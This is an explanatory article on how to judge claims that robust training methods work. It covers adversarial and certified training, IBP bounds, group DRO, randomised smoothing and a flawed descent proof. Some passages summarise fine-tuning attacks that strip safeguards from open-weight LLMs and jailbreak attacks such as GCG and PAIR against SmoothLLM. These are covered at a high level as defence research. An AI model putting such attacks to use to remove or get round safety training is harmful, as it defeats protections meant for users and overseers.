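# Evidence that a robust training method is reliable: proofs, ablations, sensitivity analyses and tests across settings

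## Robust training and what a claim of reliability says

A robust training method is a procedure designed to train a machine-learning model that keeps performing well under a stated set of changes, such as small alterations of the input, a shift in the mix of data, or tampering with the model after its release. The best-known weakness such methods address is that image classifiers, programs that assign each picture to one of several classes, can misclassify adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause errors. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained a small neural network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and it classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. When they moved every pixel by 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction raised the network's error, accuracy fell to 6.4%.

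No model withstands every conceivable change, so a claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states the changes the model must withstand. For images, this is often a limit on how much each pixel can change, such as 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, written 8/255. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, also asks for assumptions about the attacker's goals and knowledge. It warns that without a threat model, a claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

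### Four families of method

In adversarial training, the developer alters each training image with an attack and trains on the altered version. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes how the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's output is, would change with each pixel, and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss. It then returns any pixel outside the permitted range to that range, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using seven steps per image and limiting the change to each pixel to 8/255 of its full range. The network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images, and 45.8% after a 20-step PGD attack. With ordinary training, the same kind of network reached 95.2% on unaltered images, 7.9 percentage points more than with adversarial training.

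Certified training computes an upper bound on the loss over all allowed inputs, rather than searching for a bad input, and trains the network to lower that bound. A verifier, a program that proves properties of networks, can then prove more of the predictions correct. Most current methods compute the bound by interval bound propagation (IBP), which replaces each input with a range and passes the range through the network layer by layer. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) gives the example of a toy network that computes 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, so the ReLU output lies between 0 and 2, and so does the final result. This proves that the output is never negative without testing individual inputs.

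Robust training can also address threats that don't come from an attacker. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographed birds on new backgrounds. Water birds mostly appear over water and land birds over land; only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird on land. A network trained in the ordinary way classified 97.3% of test images correctly overall, but only 60.0% in its worst group. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. Combined with a strong penalty on large weights, it raised accuracy in the worst group to 84.6%, with 96.6% overall.

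The fourth family is the safety training of language models. Developers want a model's refusals, or its ignorance of dangerous subjects, to survive hostile prompts or later fine-tuning, which is further training by someone who holds the weights (the model's learned numbers). *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) proposed Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which simulates short fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model so that they fail. On a multiple-choice biosecurity test where guessing yields 25%, the unprotected model scored 70.5% and the TAR model 28.1%. After fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model averaged 35.2%. The protection also lowered the model's general knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.7%. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) showed that small variations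 on the original attacks largely undid the protection, and *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that current defences of this kind mostly fail under a systematic search for attacks.

### The objective they share

Adversarial and certified training pursue the same goal, which Mądry and colleagues wrote as a single formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

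Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L is the loss, and 𝔼 is the average over inputs x and their correct labels y drawn from the data distribution D. The change added to an input is δ, and S is the set of changes that the threat model allows. The goal is to choose the parameters that minimize the average loss when each input receives the allowed change that increases its loss most. If that average came close to zero, allowed changes could fool the model on very few inputs.

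*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) explains that computing the inner maximum exactly is NP-hard, so in practice the computation can become infeasible as networks get larger. Developers therefore approximate it. PGD finds one allowed change, and the loss there is at most the true maximum, while IBP gives an upper bound on that maximum.

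For group DRO the formula needs rearranging, because the maximum moves outside the average:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[L(\theta,\,x,\,y)\right]$$

where P_g is the distribution of data within group g. The worst case is now a whole group, not a separate alteration of each picture. TAR departs further. Its changes act on the parameters θ instead of the input, and Tamirisa and colleagues replace the maximum by an average over sampled attacks, plus a term that preserves ordinary ability. That replacement has a cost. Qi and colleagues distinguish average-case safety (will a typical user remove the safeguard by accident?) from worst-case security (can anyone remove it on purpose?), and an average over attacks is an odd thing to minimise if the claim is about security.

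### Why a test cannot settle it

A claim of robustness covers every allowed change to an input, but a test checks only some of them. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. If each can change by any whole number up to 8 in either direction, there are up to 17^3,072 permitted versions of the picture, a number with nearly 3,800 digits, and a 20-step attack tries about 20 of them.

PGD is a guided search, and there is some evidence that the guidance is good. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around single test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, though they conceded that isolated and much worse points might exist. The same paper discusses earlier work that reported 70% accuracy with pixel changes of up to 0.7. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same grey square, so no classifier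 could truly have withstood that threat model. The earlier work had used only a one-step attack. Mao and colleagues recall that many early defences failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned against the specific defence.

Because the truth is usually out of reach, papers report substitutes for it, and the names matter. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the true share that it classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. Adversarial accuracy is the share still correct after a particular attack, and certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier has proved correctness under the whole threat model. For one model, one test set and one threat model:

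certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ adversarial accuracy

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy because a model that classifies an input correctly under every allowed change also does so under the changes an attack produces. The model may also classify other inputs correctly that a better attack would have caused it to misclassify. For one of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST models, the upper bound fell from 95.6% under a one-step attack to 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts.

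A valid proof covers all allowed changes to an input, so every certified input is robust. But a robust input may not be certified, because the verifier's bounds are too loose or it runs out of time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes certificates as rigorous but often conservative.

The two bounds narrow down robust accuracy much more for some networks than for others. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues measured 64.41% certified and 67.69% adversarial accuracy for MTL-IBP, a certified training method that mixes the PGD loss with IBP's upper bound on the worst-case loss. The network's robust accuracy on that test set must lie between those two figures, which are about three points apart. For a network trained with plain PGD, they reported 72.41% adversarial and roughly 0% certified accuracy. They gave the certified figure as roughly 0%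 because the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, so it reflects the verifier's limits at least as much as the network's robustness. The PGD network may well be the more robust of the two, but these numbers cannot establish that.

Comparing such figures across papers can mislead in two ways. First, papers may use the same term differently. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) defines "robust accuracy" as accuracy under attack, including AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that many researchers use as a minimum test. In the terms used here, that is adversarial accuracy, an upper bound. Second, the threat models may differ. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares attacks that may change each feature by up to a given amount with a certificate that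 limits the overall length of the change to the same number. With many features, the attacks can make much larger changes than the certificate covers, so the inequality no longer has to hold, and finding that it does hold proves little. The paper rightly labels the comparison a consistency check.

### Four claims that travel together

The familiar claim that a method reliably improves robustness can mean that the trained model is robust, that the method beats its baseline (the method chosen for comparison), that the component named in the paper causes the gain, or that the method will work in other settings. Papers tend not to separate these meanings. The results of Sagawa and colleagues help to distinguish them because they bear on all four. Besides Waterbirds, the experiments used CelebA (celebrity portraits, to be sorted by hair colour) and MultiNLI (pairs of sentences, to be sorted by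 whether one implies or contradicts the other). Regularisation here means measures that keep a model from fitting its training data perfectly.

| Worst-group test accuracy | Standard training | Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds, default regularisation | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| CelebA, default regularisation | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong weight penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
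| MultiNLI, default regularisation | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Showing that a given model is robust requires a proof or a worst-case test. Waterbirds has only four groups, so measuring accuracy on all of them is a worst-case test, up to sampling error. The resulting 84.6% is sound, but only for those groups as they appear in the dataset. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that a moderate change in the mix of species within the minority group noticeably lowered worst-group accuracy for most of the methods compared.

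Unlike a claim of reliability, a claim that a method beats a baseline requires an equally tuned comparison. Both methods should get the same number of configurations or the same compute for tuning hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. Under the strong penalty, group DRO leads standard training on Waterbirds by 63.3 points. But that penalty severely reduces standard training's worst-group accuracy, so nobody who cared about the worst group would use it there. The lead over standard training with default regularisation is 24.6 points, which is a fairer figure and falls within the 10 to 40 points claimed in the abstract. Claims of reliability and superiority can even move in opposite directions. When Mao and colleagues retuned certified training methods, almost all of them beat their published results, but the advantage of the newer methods over the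 older ones shrank.

Attributing a method's gain to one component requires an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces that component. On CelebA, group DRO without the strong penalty gained nothing, and the penalty without group DRO lost 3.3 points. Together they gained 45.6 points, so the improvement depended on combining them. On Waterbirds, however, group DRO alone gained 16.9 points, so even a clean ablation shows a component's contribution only on the dataset tested.

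Finding out whether the method works elsewhere requires tests in other settings, where a setting is one combination of dataset, task, model, scale and threat model. The strong penalty made group DRO effective on both image tasks. Regularization also helped on MultiNLI, a text task, but in a different form. Using the language model BERT, Sagawa and colleagues found that raising the penalty left worst-group accuracy similar or worse, and only early stopping improved it.

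### A claim that someone could check

The invented sentence might be rewritten as follows, with equally invented numbers:

> On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, our method raises certified accuracy over MTL-IBP by at least 1 percentage point, averaged over five seeds, at equal or higher clean accuracy. Each pixel may change by at most 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on TinyImageNet. We tried 100 hyperparameter configurations for each method. Without the new loss term, the gain is below 0.2 points.

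A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, so "reliably" here means over five repetitions on two datasets. A critic can test the claim by giving MTL-IBP its 100 configurations and checking whether the gap closes. The choice of certified accuracy also matters, because AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the method with the higher upper bound can have the lower robust accuracy.

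The condition on clean accuracy is there because a developer can usually raise either clean or robust accuracy by lowering the other. Kaulen and colleagues go further and want each method's whole Pareto front, the set of configurations for which no other is at least as good on both clean and robust performance and better on one. Comparing single configurations can make either method look better than it is.

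For a language model that must survive fine-tuning, a limit on the attacker's resources replaces the pixel limit. Qi and colleagues suggest burglary ratings as a model, under which a TL-15 safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls it meaningless to restrict an attacker's computing power artificially, since a defence does not become more robust by making an attack take ten seconds instead of one. Tamirisa and colleagues justify their limit by arguing that an attacker with compute comparable to that needed for pre-training could build an unprotected model from scratch. The reason is fair, but it supports a far higher limit than the 500 fine-tuning steps they give as an example and use by default in their attacks.

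## Proving that a trained model is robust

A certificate is a proof that a model gives the right answer for one input under every change the threat model allows. An image classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest score. A verifier therefore has to show that the correct class scores higher than every other class for all permitted versions of the image. It can't check the versions one at a time, so it computes bounds that hold for all of them.

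### Passing intervals through a network

IBP keeps two numbers for every neuron, its lowest and highest possible value. Suppose a layer computes Wv + b, where W is a matrix of weights, and its inputs v lie between l and u. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, give the range of the output as

$$W\,\frac{l+u}{2} + b \;\pm\; |W|\,\frac{u-l}{2}$$

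where |W| is W without its minus signs. The part before ± is the layer's output at the midpoint of the inputs, and the part after it is the furthest the output can move from there. For a ReLU, IBP simply applies the function to both ends of the range.

For the toy network introduced earlier, y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with both inputs in [−1, 1], the formula gives the sum a midpoint of 0 and a half-width of 2, so y lies in [0, 2]. In this case the range is exact, because y reaches 0 when both inputs are 1 and 2 whenever their sum is zero or less.

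Intervals lose information when the same quantity appears twice. The expression x − x is always 0, but with x in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic returns [−2, 2] because it treats the two occurrences as independent, allowing the first to be 1 while the second is −1. This matters in real networks because the neurons of a layer all depend on the same inputs. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a tiny network in which two neurons both compute ReLU(x + w), with x in [−1, 1], and the output subtracts one from the other. If the weight w is 0.5, each ReLU output lies between 0 and 1.5, so IBP bounds the difference by [−1.5, 1.5], even though the true difference is 0.

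Tighter methods bound each neuron with a pair of linear functions instead of a pair of numbers. DeepPoly and CROWN, which are mathematically the same method, bound a ReLU from above by the straight line joining its values at the two ends of its input range. The lower bound is either 0 or the ReLU's input v, whichever leaves the smaller area between the bounds. In the tiny network, v runs from −0.5 to 1.5, so the ReLU output is at most 0.75v + 0.375 and at least v. The difference between the two neurons is then at most 0.375 − 0.25v, which never exceeds 0.5. By symmetry, the difference lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. This range is a third as wide as IBP's, but its width is still not 0.

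Researchers call all these approximations convex relaxations. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) cites earlier evidence that even the best of them give only very loose bounds on the robust error of already trained networks.

### Splitting the problem into cases

A method that relies only on a relaxation is incomplete, meaning it either proves robustness or returns no answer. A complete method always determines whether a harmful change exists, given enough time. Most current complete verifiers use branch and bound, which computes bounds with a relaxation and splits the problem into smaller ones where the bounds are inconclusive.

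The verifier picks a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative and treats the two cases separately. The ReLU passes a positive input on unchanged and outputs 0 for a negative one, so it is exactly linear in each case and the bounds tighten. One split is enough for the tiny network, because the difference becomes v − v in one case and 0 − 0 in the other. In a larger network, the verifier keeps splitting the unproved cases until it has proved them all or found an input that violates the property.

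Each split can double the number of cases, so fifty undecided ReLUs allow 2⁵⁰ combinations, more than a million billion. A good verifier rules out most of them without checking them individually, but the problem is NP-complete, and no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

Computing time still limits what developers can prove. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a benchmark built from recent certified networks. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the competition, had 1,000 seconds for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with a threat model of 2/255. It certified 66.04% of the images for one network and timed out on 6.58%. For a wider version of the network, it certified 60.28% and timed out on 14.33%. The timeouts on the wider network alone would take more than 16 days if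 run one after another.

Those timeouts also mean that the wider network may be more robust than the first, despite its lower certified accuracy. If the verifier settled every other image, the first network's robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%, and the wider network's is between 60.28% and 74.61%.

Verifiers can accept large models and transformers, but the properties checked tend to be narrow, or the models small and inaccurate. The competition includes a network with 138 million parameters, but some of the properties checked for it allow only a single pixel to change. Its two vision transformers, which use the architecture behind modern language models, have two and three layers and classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly.

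### Reading certified accuracy

Sorting the test images by what is known about them makes Mao and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 easier to read. The shares below follow from the clean, adversarial and certified accuracies they report.

| Share of test images | IBP | MTL-IBP | PGD training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong without any change | 32.51% | 21.18% | 11.33% |
| Wrong after an attack | 11.39% | 11.13% | 16.26% |
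| Undecided | 0.11% | 3.28% | about 72.41% |
| Proved robust | 55.99% | 64.41% | about 0% |

The gap between certified and adversarial accuracy consists of the undecided images, for which attacks have found no harmful change but no proof rules one out. The PGD network's certified accuracy of zero therefore means that no image has been proven robust, not that a harmful change has been found for every image.

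A narrow gap between the lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy does not mean that a network is more robust. The IBP network has the narrowest gap, so its robust accuracy is known almost exactly, but that accuracy is at most 56.10%. The MTL-IBP network is proven robust on 64.41% of the same images, so it is certainly more robust than the IBP network on this test set.

At 8/255, the PGD network's adversarial accuracy is 35.93% and MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is 35.41%, so these bounds allow the PGD network to be more robust by at most about half a point. However, the PGD network classifies 78.71% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 54.28% for MTL-IBP. The certificate therefore supports MTL-IBP only for someone who values the proof itself or cares far more about attacks than about ordinary use.

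Newer networks have improved on these figures. The narrower network in the 2026 competition reaches 83.54% clean accuracy and 66.04% certified accuracy at 2/255, compared with 78.82% and 64.41% for Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network.

### Certifying with random noise

Randomised smoothing uses only the network's outputs. It makes many copies of a picture, adds separate Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, lets the network classify them, and returns the most frequent class. The network and this vote together form a smoothed classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker has to move the picture before the vote can change.

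Suppose the network puts a noisy copy in the top class with probability at least p, where p is above one half. If all other classes count as one rival, the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The length of a change, or its ℓ₂ norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so the certified radius is about 1.16. A change of length 1 could alter one pixel by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

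Cohen and colleagues prove the guarantee by finding the network that would be easiest to attack, given only p. Moving the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the worst network separates the two classes by a flat boundary at right angles to that movement. After a shift of length d, even this network puts a noisy copy in the top class with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). With the numbers above, a shift of length 1 lowers the probability from 99% to about 63%, still a majority, and a shift of 1.16 lowers it to 50%. No network with the same p can do worse, so the guarantee holds for a network of any size or architecture.

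Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from noisy copies of the input. They use 100 copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to estimate its probability. They then replace p with a lower confidence bound that exceeds the true probability at most 0.1% of the time. If the bound is no higher than one half, the procedure abstains. Because the bound can be too high, the guarantee is statistical, and up to ten in 10,000 certificates could be false on average.

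Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all n copies land in the same class, the lower bound on that class's probability is 0.001^(1/n), which is always below 1. For 100,000 copies the bound is about 0.99993, which limits the radius to roughly 3.8σ, or 1.9 at σ = 0.5. Ten times as many copies would raise the cap only to about 4.3σ.

Adding more noise is a way to certify a larger radius with less computation, but it lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at radius 0.5 using σ = 0.25. At radius 3 they used σ = 1 and certified 12%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% to 44%. Certifying one image took 110 seconds.

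The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the original network may still be easy to fool. The deployed system takes a vote over a limited number of copies and abstains when the result is too close. Even within the certified radius, an attacker can make it abstain often by moving a picture to where the vote is nearly tied, without changing the class that the ideal smoothed classifier would return.

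### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Jovanović and colleagues tested whether tighter bounds, which prove more about a finished network, are also better to train with. They trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST with each of five relaxations, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3. They measured each relaxation's tightness on a separate, ordinarily trained network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against the size of the permitted change.

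| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The order is almost exactly reversed, which theory would not predict for a perfect training algorithm. HBox is strictly tighter than IBP, so for any given weights it certifies every image that IBP certifies. The best weights for hBox must therefore be at least as good as the best weights for IBP. If training with hBox gives a worse result, gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that lowers the loss, has failed to find those weights.

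Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the tighter relaxations. One is discontinuity. In their tiny network, hBox's lower bound on the difference between the two identical neurons approaches −2 as w rises towards 1, then jumps to 0 at w = 1. The gradient before the jump points towards ever worse bounds and doesn't reflect the improvement beyond it. The other is sensitivity, which measures how complicated the bounds become as functions of the weights. When the first layer's weights move along a line, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear. For CROWN and DeepZ, the bounds are ratios of polynomials, and the formula in the paper gives an upper limit of 60,000 on their degree in a network with three layers of 100 neurons. Such functions can have many poor local optima in which training gets stuck.

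Comparing five relaxations that differ in several ways at once can't isolate a cause, but a further experiment by Jovanović and colleagues comes closer. They loosened IBP by widening every interval by 1 at each end before each ReLU, and certified accuracy fell to 80.0%. They then tried variants that were strictly tighter than this loosened IBP but had jumps in their bounds. Certified accuracy rose to 81.8% with few jumps and fell to 57.0% with the most. Jumps can therefore outweigh the benefit of tighter bounds, though a few did no harm here.

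They certified each network with the relaxation used to train it, which might favour IBP. Balauca and colleagues instead used the same complete verifier for every network. IBP still came first, but its lead over DeepPoly was small on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 (37.69% to 36.72%) and larger on MNIST at 0.3 (77.23% to 66.69%).

Balauca and colleagues then tried to improve the training by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights, which smooths out jumps and makes bad local minima shallower. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, training with DeepPoly now reached 38.95%, better than IBP with or without smoothing. At 8/255 it reached 22.19%, still below the 25.72% of ordinary IBP training. The smoothed runs, unlike the ordinary ones, started from an adversarially trained network, which may account for some of the gain.

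A form of smoothing that needs less computation worked on larger networks. On a network with 1.25 million parameters, training with DeepPoly, which has tighter bounds than MTL-IBP, gave a certified accuracy of 59.34% at 2/255, against 56.36% for MTL-IBP. But DeepPoly needs too much computation to train the 17.2-million-parameter network that Mao and colleagues used, where MTL-IBP reaches 64.41%. A method with looser bounds can therefore get the better result overall if it is practical to use on a larger network.

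Most of the field instead uses training losses that are not valid bounds. SABR, for example, applies IBP only to a small box around an adversarial example, so its loss can be lower than the true worst case. This doesn't invalidate the certificate, because a separate verifier produces it after training. Kaulen and colleagues report that IBP-based methods of this kind still give the best results in 2026. A paper that claims a tighter training bound therefore still has to verify its networks after training to show that they are robust.

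### Certificates for language models

Text is harder to certify because the set of harmful changes is hard to write down. The 2026 competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, avoids the problem by verifying a small classifier, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, instead of a language model. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30. For each sentence, the benchmark uses the smallest box that contains the 30-number forms of a set of generated rewordings. The verifier must prove that the classifier gives the right class everywhere in the box. The proof doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside the box or the language model that produces the numbers.

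For chat models, researchers have adapted the idea of smoothing to jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training. SmoothLLM makes N copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and goes by the majority of the model's responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states its certificate formally. If each altered copy fails to jailbreak the model with probability α, the defence succeeds with probability

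$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

For N = 10 and α = 0.8, this is about 99.4%. The formula is ordinary counting, so the certificate's reliability depends on how α is obtained. The certificate assumes that the attack is "k-unstable", meaning it always fails once at least k characters of its text have changed. Under that assumption, α is the chance that random edits change at least k of those characters.

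*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that the assumption rarely holds. The paper tested GCG, an attack guided by gradients, and PAIR, which works through the meaning of the prompt. Both attacks' success rates declined exponentially as more characters changed, but did not drop to zero at some k. The paper therefore proposes a weaker assumption, that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes. If ε were 0.25 in the example, α could be as low as 0.6, and the guarantee would fall from 99.4% to about 83%. The lower guarantee is more realistic, but ε is measured on known attacks. A new attack that tolerates random edits better would violate the assumption and invalidate the certificate.

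Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, instead offer a guarantee against attacks that change at most a certain number of tokens, the small pieces of text a language model processes. Their method randomly removes parts of the user's text, keeps the structural parts of the prompt fixed, and combines the results. On Llama-3, the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. The 1.2% was measured against particular attacks and is not a certified rate. Cheng and colleagues call the certificate deterministic, but that would require counting every possible removal. A vote over a random sample gives a statistical guarantee, as it does for images. An attacker who rewrites the whole request may also change more tokens than the certificate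 covers.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate holds only for its own threat model, and certificates that look alike can cover very different changes. On a CIFAR-10 picture, changing all 3,072 values by 2/255 gives a change of length 0.43, well within the smoothing radius of 1.16 calculated above, but changing them all by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, which is outside it. On a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, even 2/255 gives a length of about 3.0. Changes such as rotation need a separate proof, and the range that a verifier can handle may be tiny. One benchmark in the 2026 competition involves a camera moving through a room, and in one example the camera may move by a hundredth of a millimetre.

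Certified accuracy is measured on a particular test set, so a developer who receives a new picture has to run the verifier again, usually without knowing the correct label. The verifier can then prove that the network's answer won't change, but not that the answer is correct.

Verifiers may contain bugs, and ordinary benchmarks don't always reveal them because nobody knows the right answer for the hard cases. The competition therefore includes problems with known answers. One set contains hidden counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding, so a verifier that reports a proof of robustness on these problems is wrong. Another set consists of small networks built from logical formulas that are known to be satisfiable or unsatisfiable. A team loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a right one.

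Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many verification algorithms are designed for exact real numbers, but computers run networks with limited precision, and the result can depend on the order of operations. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that exceeded the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues note that one verifier could then correctly prove a property while another "correctly" refuted a slightly relaxed version of it. In 2026 a counterexample had to stay exactly within the input limits and run on a fixed version of the software. The organisers acknowledge that the verdict can still depend on numerical details when an input lies extremely close to the boundary.

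A certificate applies to one set of weights. If the developer retrains the network with a different seed, every image needs a new proof, and the old proofs don't guarantee that the new network will do as well.

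## Proving that the training method works

A theorem about the training procedure could do more than a certificate because it would cover every network the procedure produces. It might show that each training step lowers the worst-case loss, that training converges to a good solution, or that robustness on the training images carries over to new ones. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues derived the first of these guarantees for adversarial training from a classical theorem, but in 2023 another group showed that the derivation contains a mistake.

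### The descent guarantee and its counterexample

Each round of adversarial training adjusts the weights to lower the loss at the input change that PGD found. This could fail because a different change may become the worst one as soon as the weights move. Mądry and colleagues argued that the method still works, using Danskin's 1960s theorem about functions defined as a maximum.

Let φ(θ) be the highest loss that any allowed change to one image can cause when the weights are θ. Danskin's theorem assumes that the set of allowed changes is compact (closed and bounded, for a set of pixel changes) and that the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights varies continuously. It then gives the slope of φ as the weights move in a direction h:

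$$\varphi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)} h^\top\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

Here S*(θ) contains every change that attains the highest loss. If there is only one, φ has an ordinary gradient, which equals the gradient of the loss at that change, and a small enough step against this gradient lowers φ. Mądry and colleagues also stated in a corollary that a small enough step against the loss gradient at any worst-case change lowers φ, even if several changes are tied.

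*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample to the corollary. It showed that a step based on an optimal adversarial example can raise the worst-case loss, however small the learning rate.

An example with two weights shows why. Suppose two changes to an image tie for the highest loss at θ = (0, 0). Measured relative to that shared loss, change A gives a loss of θ₁ and change B gives −2θ₁ + θ₂. Their gradients are (1, 0) and (−2, 1). The table shows what happens when the weights move by a small multiple t of each direction.

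| Direction of the step | Loss from A | Loss from B | Worst-case loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Against A's gradient: (−1, 0) | −t | +2t | +2t |
| Against B's gradient: (2, −1) | +2t | −5t | +2t |
| Against their average: (0.5, −0.5) | +0.5t | −1.5t | +0.5t |
| (−1, −3) | −t | −t | −t |

Both losses fall after a step in the direction opposite to (0.1, 0.3), which is the mix of the two gradients with weights of 0.7 on A and 0.3 on B. A step against either gradient alone, or against their plain average, does not lower both losses.

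In the proof, Mądry and colleagues set h equal to the gradient at one worst-case change and showed that the slope of φ in that direction is positive. Their one mistake was to conclude from this that φ must fall in the opposite direction. That would follow if φ were differentiable, because opposite directions would then have opposite slopes. But a maximum of several tied losses can have a kink, where it can rise in both directions. In the example, the slope is 1 in the direction (1, 0) and 2 in the direction (−1, 0).

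The absolute value function has the simplest kink. Cevher, one of Latorre's co-authors, uses it in the lecture slides *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning*, writing |x| as the maximum of xδ over δ between −1 and 1. At x = 0, every δ is tied. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so gradient descent would lower x, but any move away from 0 raises |x|. The two-weight model is more troubling because its loss could have been lowered.

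The same inference is valid when the inner problem is a minimum. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) uses it for an attacker who can alter both the input and the model to lower the attacker's own loss. If several inputs tie for the lowest loss, lowering the loss at one of them is enough to lower the minimum, whereas lowering a maximum requires lowering the loss at every tied input.

### Ties, near ties and missed maxima

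There is evidence that images have many changes that are almost equally bad. Cevher's slides show that PGD runs from different starting points end at clearly different changes with very similar losses. Mądry and colleagues also got similar losses when they restarted PGD, which suggested that it searches well, but the changes it reached were about as far apart as random points in the permitted range. The descent guarantee needs the worst case to be unique, and these results make that doubtful.

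*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a geometric reason. Threat models often permit much larger changes than the smallest one that makes the network misclassify a given image. A whole region of changes then causes an error, and a loss that simply counts errors has the same value for all of them.

With the losses developers actually use, near ties are more likely than exact ones. In a near tie the theorem holds, but only for very small steps. Suppose the loss from change A in the example is higher than the loss from B by a small amount d. A step of size t against A's gradient takes A's loss to d − t and B's to 2t, so the worst-case loss falls if t is less than d/2 and rises if t is more. If d is 0.01 and t is 0.1, it rises from 0.01 to 0.2. Training as a whole may still make progress, because the developer minimises an average over many images and a step that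 raises the loss on one may lower it on others, but Danskin's theorem doesn't establish that it will.

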